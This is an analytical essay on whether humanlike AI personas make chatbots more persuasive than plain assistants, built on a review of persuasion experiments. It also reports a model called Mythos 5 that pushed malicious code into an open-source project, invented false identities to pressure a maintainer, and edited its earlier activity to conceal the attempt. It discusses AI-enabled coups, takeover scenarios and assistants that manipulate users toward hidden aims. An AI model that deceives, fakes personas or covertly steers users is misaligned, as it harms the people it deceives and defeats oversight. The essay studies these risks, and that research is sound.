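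In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer rejected the change, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

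Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, or specifically told it not to. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The model's behaviour was misaligned, but it was trying to finish its assignment and had no apparent wish for power. The institute couldn't say when the model understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test, and early analysis gave mixed results. The institute also couldn't say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

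The maintainer had no bond of friendship or sympathy with Mythos 5, though the false identities did count as humanlike personas in the minimal sense that they made an AI look like people. They also show that an agent with internet access can invent new personas, whereas a misaligned model confined to a chat window probably has to use whichever one its developer gave it.

Because the attempt failed, it shows what a model was prepared to do but gives little evidence of what works. A slower approach has worked for humans. In the XZ Utils case, discovered in 2024, someone calling themselves Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing useful code to an open-source project before adding a hidden backdoor. That person seems to have earned trust mostly by being competent and helpful, as Carlsmith's chimps do.

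### When a plan needs fewer people

Humans who plot to seize power also need allies. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI could remove this check by doing their work. The danger is greatest if the systems are loyal to one leader, openly or in secret, or if a small group has sole access to the most capable ones. A general with an army of obedient machines would not need the public to be attached to a humanlike persona such as Maya.

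This counts against the importance of cultivated allies, including for a misaligned AI. Carlsmith expects automated factories and weapons to be much easier for an AI to control than ones that need human workers, so human help should become less valuable as automation spreads. By the end of the AI 2027 scenario, robots have made human cooperation unnecessary, and the AI kills almost everyone.

Until then, people have to put the machines in place. The plotters described by Davidson and colleagues can use AI systems against others only after armed forces and governments adopt them, and the same is true of a misaligned AI. The people deciding whether to adopt a system will probably care more about test results, cost and what rival countries are doing than about how personable it is. A persona could still affect how closely they check the system afterwards.

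An AI that needs only a few helpers can also be selective about whom it recruits. Even Lopez's highest guess is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, so a persona could have almost no effect on the average user and still produce thousands of devoted ones. An experiment that reports average effects could easily miss them. But they would be useful to an AI only if some of them had something it needed, like a password or a committee vote, and most of the people in Lopez's cases had little to offer beyond a Reddit account.

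## The case that fluent conversation does most of the work

Sceptics about personas can accept that people do favours for AIs they like. They doubt that Maya would get much more out of people than the text box would. In their view, an AI is influential mostly because it can answer any question or objection at once with something relevant, and every chatbot built on the same model can do that. The argument runs as follows:

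1. An AI persuades people mainly by giving them a lot of relevant information quickly.
2. A plain assistant can do this as well as one with a humanlike persona.
3. People see something like a person in any fluent system, so taking away the name and the warmth removes little of whatever influence comes from seeming human.
4. Overt warmth can look like salesmanship, which makes a system less credible.
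5. So a persona adds little leverage, and people who worry about AI influence shouldn't spend much of their attention on personas.

Sceptics can still think that AI influence is harmful. If they are right, a plain assistant that quietly favours one fund is about as dangerous as Maya, and a regulator who restricted only companion apps would miss most of the problem.

If seeming human doesn't help a persuader, Maya has no advantage over the text box. Even if it does help, the text box already has most of the same advantage, because users half-treat it as a person too.

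### Information rather than charm

Much of the support for premise 1 comes from experiments that gave the same models different persuasion strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies in political experiments from 2025, and supplying facts and evidence worked best. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about a person's own experiences and listens without judging, is probably the closest of the eight to how Maya behaves. It worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

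Listening also did poorly in a US study. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 try to change people's views on immigration or schools. One version used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change, and was often the least effective. But the model offered no arguments of its own in that version, so the study doesn't show what patient listening would add to a good argument.

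*Just the facts* took the opposite approach, removing elements from a conversation that was known to work. GPT-4 argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. It still reduced their belief when it was concise, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the model had to persuade people without counterevidence. This is fairly direct evidence for premise 1, but conspiracy theories are a favourable case for it because there are usually plenty of facts to cite against them. Facts would be much less useful to an AI trying to persuade someone to keep a secret from their sister.

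Sceptics can also point to the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues slowed to human speed, which seemed more human but persuaded less. However, the slower AI also made far fewer claims, so it may have gained a little persuasiveness by seeming human and lost more by having less to say. The human persuaders in the same experiments are perhaps better evidence, because those who relied mainly on stories, shared values or attentive listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

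Premise 1 is weaker for actions than for opinions. In the petition experiments described earlier, telling the AI to supply lots of information was the worst strategy for getting signatures. But the right kind of information may still work. When Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI raise money for Save the Children by explaining what donations achieve, it increased giving, relative to a control group, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

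These results don't show that people respond to good reasons. In the experiments with expert persuaders, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues think people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If so, an AI could manipulate people with information as well as with affection, and using information wouldn't require a persona.

### What a plain assistant already has

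Maya's name gives her no extra facts about the fund, but people may tell her things they wouldn't type into a text box, and she could use what she learns to tailor her pitch. Sceptics can reply that tailoring seems to achieve little. Hackenburg and colleagues found that none of the several ways they tried of adapting arguments to a person's opinions and background added more than one point on a 100-point scale. Argyle and colleagues found that a message written for a particular person worked no better than a generic one. This reply works well for political opinions but less well for Maya, because neither team gave its models the kind of information people share with a close friend.

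Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested humanlike presentation more directly. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and they varied whether the model wrote in a humanlike style. Neither change made a detectable difference, and the researchers credit the model's success to its facts and evidence. However, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI. If that perception is a handicap, a persona might reduce it but probably wouldn't remove it, since people who use companion apps generally know that they are talking to an AI.

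Premise 3 relies on the ELIZA effect. Freire and colleagues add that just presenting a language model as an assistant can lead users to expect it to behave like a person. Plain assistants can also seem warm. Participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues rated even the version without emojis and greetings above the midpoint for warmth. People who didn't know whether they were talking to a human or a machine found the fundraising AI more empathetic than the professional fundraisers.

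If a plain assistant already seems warm, three emojis can't add much. But this doesn't tell us much about Maya, who also remembers last week's conversation and says she missed you. People can find someone warm for ten minutes without being willing to lend them money.

### When warmth looks like salesmanship

Premise 4 implies that people will be wary of Maya's warmth, as they might be of an overly friendly salesman. This prediction assumes that warmth makes people suspect an attempt to persuade them and that this suspicion makes them harder to persuade.

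Only the second claim has been tested carefully, and the results are mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they knew it intended to persuade them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a similar effect for chatbots that people believe are politically biased. But in *Just the facts*, the AI still reduced belief in conspiracy theories after participants had been told it was trying to change their minds. These results may be compatible, since a chatbot can become less persuasive and still change people's minds.

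Yazan and colleagues found that warmth on its own made their assistant less persuasive. They suggest that praise may have revealed an intent to persuade and that emojis may have made the assistant look less competent, but they tested neither explanation. Warmth did not detectably reduce persuasiveness when the assistant also related its answers to the user's job or hobbies, so people may have been reacting to a mismatch in style rather than to warmth itself.

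Some evidence points the other way. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its advice was worse. This is uncomfortably close to the case of Maya and her fund. Premise 4 is probably true of clumsy warmth from a stranger, but people who have known a persona for months have had plenty of time to stop suspecting that it is trying to sell them something.

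### Doubts about the psychology of influence

The case for personas borrows a good deal from popular psychology, especially the principles of influence associated with Robert Cialdini. A literature review posted on LessWrong, a forum with many readers interested in AI risk, went back to the studies behind those principles. It found strong evidence that people conform to groups and obey authority, but much less for the principles that would help Maya:

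- Liking someone is supposed to make people comply with their requests, but researchers have done surprisingly little to test this directly.
- Reciprocity, the urge to return a favour, had mixed results, and in one study it had weakened considerably after a week.
- Flattery makes people like the flatterer. According to a meta-analysis of 69 studies, this liking doesn't necessarily get the flatterer anything.
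- Getting someone to agree to a small request first makes them only slightly more likely to agree to a larger one, and nearly half the studies in one meta-analysis found no effect or the opposite effect.
- Familiarity increases liking at first, but the effect peaks after 10 to 20 exposures and then declines.

The reviewer concludes that neither a misaligned AI nor a person misusing one could easily rely on persuading individuals. A Google DeepMind experiment discussed in the review supports this conclusion. A model told to use manipulative tactics used over three times as many of them as a model given only a persuasive goal, but it had no significantly greater effect on participants.

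The review is a useful corrective, but it supports the sceptics less than it seems to. The evidence on liking is limited mainly because there have been few experiments, which should make us less confident in either direction. And if it is hard to get people to do things, it is hard for the text box as well as the persona, so the review lowers the estimate of both systems' influence but provides little evidence about the difference between them.

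The well-supported principles of influence fit the sceptics' case better. An AI in a plain text box can sound authoritative without acting like a friend. Conformity depends on a group rather than a single companion, and an AI with internet access could try to fake a group, as Mythos 5 did when it invented several people to put pressure on a maintainer.

The reviewer is a fairly thorough sceptic about persuasion, but worries more about dependence on AI than about one-off persuasion and asks for more research on the long-term influence of companions. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an older forum post, also treats persuasion in short interactions and manipulation by companions as separate possibilities. The experiments behind premises 1 to 4 were nearly all short. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and that messages between people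 who know each other can be unusually effective.

### The intermediate view

Someone could accept nearly all of the sceptics' evidence and still worry about personas. On this view, a persona adds almost nothing to an AI's influence over the average user, but it may add a great deal for a few people who are isolated or unwell, or who live in cultures that researchers have barely studied. Those people could be enough for a misaligned AI that needs only a few helpers.

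In an invented example, researchers ask users to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to move their savings into the fund. Most users find Maya slightly irritating, but 1% become devoted to her.

| Users | Share of all users | Extra willingness with Maya, compared with the text box |
|---|---|---|
| Most people | 99% | −0.4 points |
| Devoted users | 1% | +40 points |
| Average | 100% | about 0 points |

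The average effect is 0.99 × (−0.4) + 0.01 × 40, which is 0.004 points. An experiment with 300 people per group would include about three potential devotees in Maya's group, and its confidence interval might run from −3 to +3 points. The researchers would correctly report that Maya made no detectable difference on average. But if a million people used her, 10,000 of them would be 40 points more willing to hand over their savings.

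A bigger experiment wouldn't necessarily help, because the true average effect is about zero. Even if Maya irritated nobody, the average effect would be only 0.4 points, and the researchers would need around 17,000 people per group for the interval to exclude zero. It would be far cheaper to identify and recruit likely devoted users.

Isolated people are the obvious candidates for this kind of influence. The LessWrong review describes research on older Americans in which a rise in loneliness tended to precede a rise in vulnerability to financial exploitation by about two weeks. One likely reason is that lonely people have nobody to ask whether an investment sounds sensible. In classic conformity experiments, a single dissenter made people much less likely to go along with a group's wrong answer, and someone who talks only to Maya hears from no dissenter.

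But isolation should make people more vulnerable to the text box too. The intermediate view is right only if the persona makes a bigger difference to isolated people than to everyone else. This is plausible, because Maya offers company and isolated people have little of it, but evidence that lonely people are easy to defraud doesn't show that the persona affects them more.

The claim about cultures is even less tested. Hackenburg et al. and Yazan et al. recruited people in the UK, and Argyle et al. recruited people in the US. Boissin et al. warn that their result may not hold in other cultures, partly because the model's tone and style of argument probably reflect Anglo-American norms.

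Some experiments have looked for differences between groups of users. Argyle and colleagues found that the relative effects of their four approaches were similar whatever people's starting opinions were. But comparing large groups defined by political opinion could easily miss an effect on a devoted 1% of users. That possibility also makes the intermediate view hard to refute, since its supporters can explain away any average effect of zero by pointing to people the experiment missed. For the view to be worth much as a prediction, they have to say in advance who those people are.

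### The facts in dispute

The three views differ on five factual questions:

- How much can a plain-text chatbot already persuade people, and how much does that leave for a persona to add?
- If the content of a conversation stays the same, do humanlike cues change what people believe or do?
- Does a persona gain influence over weeks and months, or does the effect wear off?
- In real cases where people came to harm after talking to chatbots, did the persona contribute, or might a plain system have done the same damage?
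- Are people more likely to trust or obey a machine when it has a body?

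## How persuasive plain-text chatbots already are

The more persuasive plain-text chatbots already are, the less a persona like Maya may be able to add. Researchers have measured the persuasiveness of these chatbots much more thoroughly than that of personas. In most of the experiments, they told a standard AI model what to argue and how to argue it, but didn't give it a character. The models still had an assistant's usual polite manner, so the results apply to the kind of chatbot most people already use, rather than to a machine with no personality.

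### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 issues in total. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The Oxford Internet Institute, which took part in the study, counts nearly 77,000 participants. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) gives the number as more than 42,000, perhaps because many people took part more than once.

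The average version of the chatbot shifted opinions by 9.4 points. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, when people talked to them than when people read a 200-word argument the model had written. Readers can't get a reply to their objections from a written message, so this fits the sceptics' view that relevant replies account for much of a chatbot's persuasiveness.

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared several ways of making a chatbot more persuasive:

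| Change to the chatbot | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| A newer GPT-4o, about the same size but with different post-training | 3.5 points |
| Open-source models that send the most promising of at least 12 draft replies | 2.3 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Information about the user | 0.4 points |

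Post-training shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. Post-training methods aimed at persuasion raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. In the most successful one, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone. At every turn, the chatbot drafted several replies and sent the one that the second model predicted would be most persuasive. This took a small open-source model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A scammer could therefore get a very persuasive chatbot without access to the best models.

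Judging by the table, a 2-point gain from Maya's persona would be about as large as the gain from a well-chosen prompt.

The basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the information prompt shifted them by 10.6. Moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing both did worse than the basic instruction. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's own account of the study, reports that the storytelling prompt, which told the model to share personal experiences and build a narrative, also improved persuasion less than the information prompt did.

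Rapport did poorly in this test, although the test was a hard one. Listening leaves less time to argue in a nine-minute chat, and it may help only if the person comes back.

### Claim density

Information seems to persuade people largely through claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. Across the versions Hackenburg and colleagues tested, claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness, and 75% among models that had their developers' own post-training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when prompted to use facts, and fewer than 10 with other prompts.

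Many of the extra claims were wrong. The share of that model's claims rated accurate in fact-checking fell from 78% to 62% with the information prompt. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, though. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, accuracy fell because a model that keeps producing claims eventually runs out of good ones.

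Participants were poor at detecting false claims. In the later experiments with expert persuaders, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with how strongly people felt their partner had lied or made things up. A misaligned text-only chatbot could apparently mislead people quite badly without losing their trust, at least over a single conversation.

The researchers randomly assigned prompts rather than numbers of claims, so asking for evidence could also have helped in other ways, such as by making messages longer. The experiments with experts are evidence against length as the explanation, because the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words. The AI's advantage also did not come from sounding more certain, since it used fewer emphatic words than the humans did.

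Hackenburg and colleagues tested the combinations of model, training and prompt that they expected to persuade best, none of which included a humanlike persona. These chatbots shifted people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who had initially disagreed. The chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation, and almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

### Against people who persuade for a living

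In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI's persuasiveness with that of increasingly skilled people. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift against control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
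| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

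The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, and the most persuasive debater won £1,000. The coaching tool let them question the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After the coaching they made about 50% more claims, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance.

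Averages could hide a few highly persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments. None of the estimates was higher than the AI's. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The canvassers matter most for the question of personas, because building quick rapport with strangers is a large part of their job. They had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, yet they did no better than the tournament's amateurs. But they were used to speaking, not typing, so they may have been less persuasive over text.

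### More human and less persuasive

The most direct evidence on the dispute comes from the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues limited to human speed and message length. It seemed 7.5 points more humanlike than the unlimited AI but was 4.2 points less persuasive (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5).

The limit cut the average number of claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much people had learned fell by nearly 12 points each. People also felt 6.8 points less understood and enjoyed the conversation 6.4 points less. So an AI can seem more human and still build less rapport with people.

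If seeming human made an AI much more persuasive, it should have made up for more of the lost information. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit, because it changed speed, length, claims and human-likeness at the same time.

The debaters' results suggest that persuasion may depend on more than the number of claims. Judging by the increase Hackenburg and colleagues report, the coached debaters made only about 5 claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as an AI that made 12. They may have chosen better arguments, or people may respond differently to a human writer.

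A statistical comparison of humans and AI at the same number of claims is consistent with a small human advantage, but not a large one. Without the limited AI, the estimate favoured the AI by 0.9 points, with an interval from 3.0 points in the AI's favour to 1.1 in the humans'. With the limited AI included, the estimate favoured the humans by 1.4 points, and the interval only just included zero.

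The limited AI seemed human partly because it was slow and brief. Maya wouldn't face that trade-off, because she could greet a user warmly and then send 300 words of evidence within a second. Experiments that vary warmth while keeping the arguments the same are a better test of her than this experiment.

She would also have a history with the user, whereas every persuader in these experiments was a stranger. The results therefore don't show whether an AI that people know and trust would be more persuasive than one they have just met. The researchers do cite recent large studies that suggest a warmer medium may not help much. Political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and adding attentive, non-judgemental listening to video conversations didn't make them more persuasive.

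### Money and signatures

In the fundraising experiment for Save the Children, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it. The experiment compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Talking with a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p compared with a neutral chat, and talking with the AI raised it by about 21p. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, and those who gave donated more.

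Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the researchers' claims about real behaviour are substantially overstated because the sums were tiny. Giving away 21p of a windfall is very different from moving one's savings. The comparison with professionals doing their usual work is still informative, because the canvassers faced the same low stakes.

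In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 14,779 people to consider signing one of eight real petitions. Signing meant going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive messages from the organisation. A short conversation with an AI made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first study and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

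How much people said they had learned was a very good predictor of changes in support (r = 0.87 in the first study), but it didn't predict signing. An exploratory analysis offers a plausible reason for this mismatch between changing opinions and getting signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from getting existing supporters to act on their views.

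Someone who already half wants to invest in Maya's fund may likewise need a push more than a list of facts. But the petition study doesn't show that the push has to come from a friend. The most effective prompt combined all the strategies. The next two strategies, both of which a plain-text chatbot can use, were helping people plan exactly when and how they would act and asking for small commitments that led up to a larger one.

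The choice of strategy made fairly little difference to signing, so Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to influencing behaviour may be getting people into the conversation rather than choosing the right technique.

Opinion and action are only weakly linked, so an experiment on opinions could overstate or understate how much a persona helps Maya get signatures. Even if it found that a persona changed opinions, she might get no more signatures.

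### How long the effect lasts

One conversation doesn't have a large permanent effect. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had talked to experts or AI about policy, and 2,782 of them rated the same issues again, after a median gap of ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

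The researchers preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up, so its result deserves a little less confidence. Still, if participants in the main experiments had just told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, the AI's effect probably wouldn't have been detectable months later.

The effect on giving didn't last. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, the researchers gave people another £1 and asked again. Those who had spoken to the AI or to a canvasser did not give detectably more than the control group.

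How much this fading matters depends on the AI's goal. If it persuades someone to move their savings into a fund, the money has moved even if they later lose interest in the fund. But an AI that needs people to keep voting or vouching for it would have to keep renewing its influence. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

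### Chatbots with a hidden aim

Participants in the political experiments could usually see what the chatbot was arguing for, but Maya's purpose is secret. A few experiments have tested ordinary assistants with a secret purpose.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. One group discussed the decisions with a neutral assistant, a second with an assistant that had a hidden aim, and a third with an assistant that had a hidden aim and a set of psychological tactics, including charm, guilt trips and making the user feel good.

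In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases after talking to the neutral assistant and in 42.3% after talking to the one with just a hidden aim. Adding the tactics made no difference, with a rate of 41.5%. The financial scenarios gave a similar picture. Both manipulative assistants produced harmful switches in roughly 60% of cases, against about a third for the neutral one. (Sabour and colleagues give the neutral figure as 35.8% in one place and 28.3% in another.)

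The tactics are relevant to Maya because the assistant mostly chose the pleasant ones. In the emotional scenarios, nearly half of its replies tried to make the user feel good. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of people who were exposed to the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only the hidden aim. This gives some support to the idea that charm can look like salesmanship. But each of the six groups had only about 39 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the tactics. Participants also had nothing at stake in their choices.

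A larger experiment tested whether an assistant with a secret aim is more persuasive when it has information about its user. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. Assistants given a harmful incentive, such as steering people towards sponsored products, moved beliefs in the intended direction by 9.7 points. When the assistant also had a profile of the user's demographics, values and personality, the shift was 10.4 points, which isn't a significant difference.

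Assistants with a benevolent hidden aim, such as recommending cheaper alternatives, had little or no effect. Shen and colleagues point out that participants may already have agreed with the benevolent advice, leaving little room for change. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people are easier to lead astray than to help.

The personalization result adds to the sceptics' evidence that tailoring achieves little. However, this experiment did not clearly separate the plain assistant from Maya. One of the harmful incentives was to increase the user's emotional dependence, which Shen and colleagues illustrate with an assistant that offers to be the one place a lonely person comes to. An ordinary model can start to act like a companion if that serves its objective.

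Trust can also grow without a designed persona. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief. People whose AI promoted the theory found the AI more informative and collaborative than people whose AI argued against it, and they reported greater trust in AI. The two groups differed in which side the AI argued, not in whether it had a name or a friendly manner.

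Costello and colleagues also found that telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and that a later correction could undo the damage. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. These results are reassuring about misuse by outsiders, but less so about a misaligned model, which may not follow an instruction to be accurate.

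A Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in the US, UK and India found that a more recent model, Gemini 3 Pro, could also influence beliefs and spending decisions, especially in finance, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* (2026).

### From the laboratory to the world

Linch thinks AI's overall persuasive ability is currently somewhere between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional. The experiments suggest a higher rating, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved outside them. Linch also defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and starting new ideologies. A chatbot could be mediocre at most of these even if it won every fourteen-minute argument.

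Some evidence suggests that laboratory tests underestimate how persuasive AI is. OpenAI had people rate GPT-4o's arguments against those written by users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. Researchers from Zurich later let GPT-4o post on the forum without telling anyone, and Linch reports that its accounts reached the 98th percentile. The two figures measure different things, since the first reflects how good an argument looks and the second whether it changed somebody's mind.

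The Reddit experiment also didn't test plain chatbots, because the model posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Such identities could make an argument much more convincing, since its author would seem to have relevant experience or authority. The percentile doesn't show how much they contributed. Linch thinks the deception is a reason to take the result more seriously, because people who misuse AI won't follow research ethics either.

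Reports of deliberate misuse are becoming more common. In December 2025, AISI saw little evidence that anyone was using conversational AI to persuade people maliciously at scale. A year later, AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) summarized dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants and listed recent cases of misuse. State-linked groups had used AI to build false identities and get jobs in Western companies, extremist groups had used it to expand recruitment, and influence operations had used it to produce material quickly in many languages. AISI points out that these examples don't show how effective the influence was. In at least the first case, the AI helped someone pass as a different human, which is a use of personas quite unlike Maya's.

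Simon, an Oxford academic who studies AI's effects on society, thinks that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention or shifting a view they already hold. The experiments paid people to talk about politics with a chatbot, which few would choose to do in their free time. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That is a useful saving for a campaign, but much smaller than the near-zero cost of generating the text would suggest.

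The attention problem affects the two versions of our chatbot differently. The text box can discuss investments only when somebody asks about them. Maya's users may open the app every evening to talk to her, and she can bring up the fund in any conversation. A persona could therefore add influence by giving an AI more chances to persuade people, even if it didn't make the AI's arguments more convincing. The experiments with paid participants couldn't have detected this effect, because they guaranteed the chatbot an audience.

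## What experiments on humanlike cues have found

Besides giving an AI more chances to persuade people, a persona might make each attempt more persuasive, so that Maya would sway people more than the text box would with the same arguments and the same ten minutes. Several experiments have tested this by making a chatbot more or less humanlike for a single conversation while keeping its underlying model, its task and sometimes its arguments the same. Most found little or no effect on what people decided, but most also changed the chatbot only slightly.

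### What makes a chatbot seem human

For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes, in their own languages, on everyday topics such as food. Everyone knew it was a chatbot, and its instructions stopped it from claiming a body or emotions. Even so, 68% rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% put it towards the "conscious" end of a scale.

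When people explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, they gave more mundane reasons. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether it understood their point of view, 22% how fast it replied and 18% whether it seemed authentic. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, and the same was true of morality, a soul and warmth. (These percentages are rough. A language model sorted the answers, and it agreed only moderately with human coders.)

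Flow, understanding and speed are mostly features of fluent conversation, which the text box also offers. This fits the sceptics' claim that a plain assistant already seems fairly human. But people often don't know what has influenced them, so warmth could have affected them even though they didn't mention it.

In an experiment by Reani and colleagues, 1,256 people, nearly all American, asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings and received a specific recommendation. The researchers varied whether the adviser had a human photo or a picture of a computer, the name David or a bot number, and a friendly, chatty tone or a dry, procedural one. On a seven-point scale of human-likeness, the friendly tone added 0.29 points, the photo 0.20, and the name less than 0.01. Giving a chatbot a human name probably does almost nothing by itself. An adviser with all three humanlike features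 scored 0.57 points higher than one with none.

Some of the behaviour people expect from a companion can backfire. *CompanionSim* (2026) used synthetic data to study human-AI relationships and found that companionship behaviours as a whole had no significant effect on ratings of a chatbot's human-likeness or on emotional trust in it. Claims by the chatbot about its relationship with the user lowered both ratings and made it less likeable. Disclaimers that it was an AI also made it less likeable. A relationship claim such as "I've missed you" probably sounds odder from a chatbot the user has just met than from one they have known for a year.

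### Identical arguments with added warmth

Yazan and colleagues ran the cleanest test of tone, in an experiment that held the arguments fixed. They asked 407 people in the UK to imagine a city planning a flood barrier. In the scenario, a panel of experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they approved the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterward, they answered both questions again.

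The researchers varied whether the assistant used the praising greetings and emojis described earlier (warmth) and whether it explained its points with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies (tailoring).

| Assistant | Fall in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who switched to rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 points | 60.3% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54.2% |
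| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 points | 57.5% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56.4% |

After adjusting for differences between participants, Yazan and colleagues estimate that warmth made the untailored assistant 7.7 points less persuasive (95% interval 1.1 to 14.3 points less). They estimate that it made the tailored assistant 4.0 points more persuasive, though the interval ran from 2.6 points less to 10.6 points more. Averaged over both, the estimated effect of warmth was a 1.9-point decrease in persuasion (interval 6.5 points less to 2.8 points more).

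The finding that warmth backfires depends on a fairly complicated pattern across four groups of about 100 people. Warm answers were also easier to read, and once the researchers accounted for readability, the loss from warmth alone was no longer statistically significant. The average is more useful for our question. It makes a benefit of more than about 3 points unlikely for this kind of warmth, but is compatible with a benefit of 2 points.

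Neither cue detectably changed people's decisions. Across all the assistants, 57% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it moved towards the experts. These are large shifts for a chatbot with no persona, but every participant talked to an assistant, so we can't tell how many would have changed their minds just from answering twice. The city was also fictional, and nobody lost anything by choosing badly.

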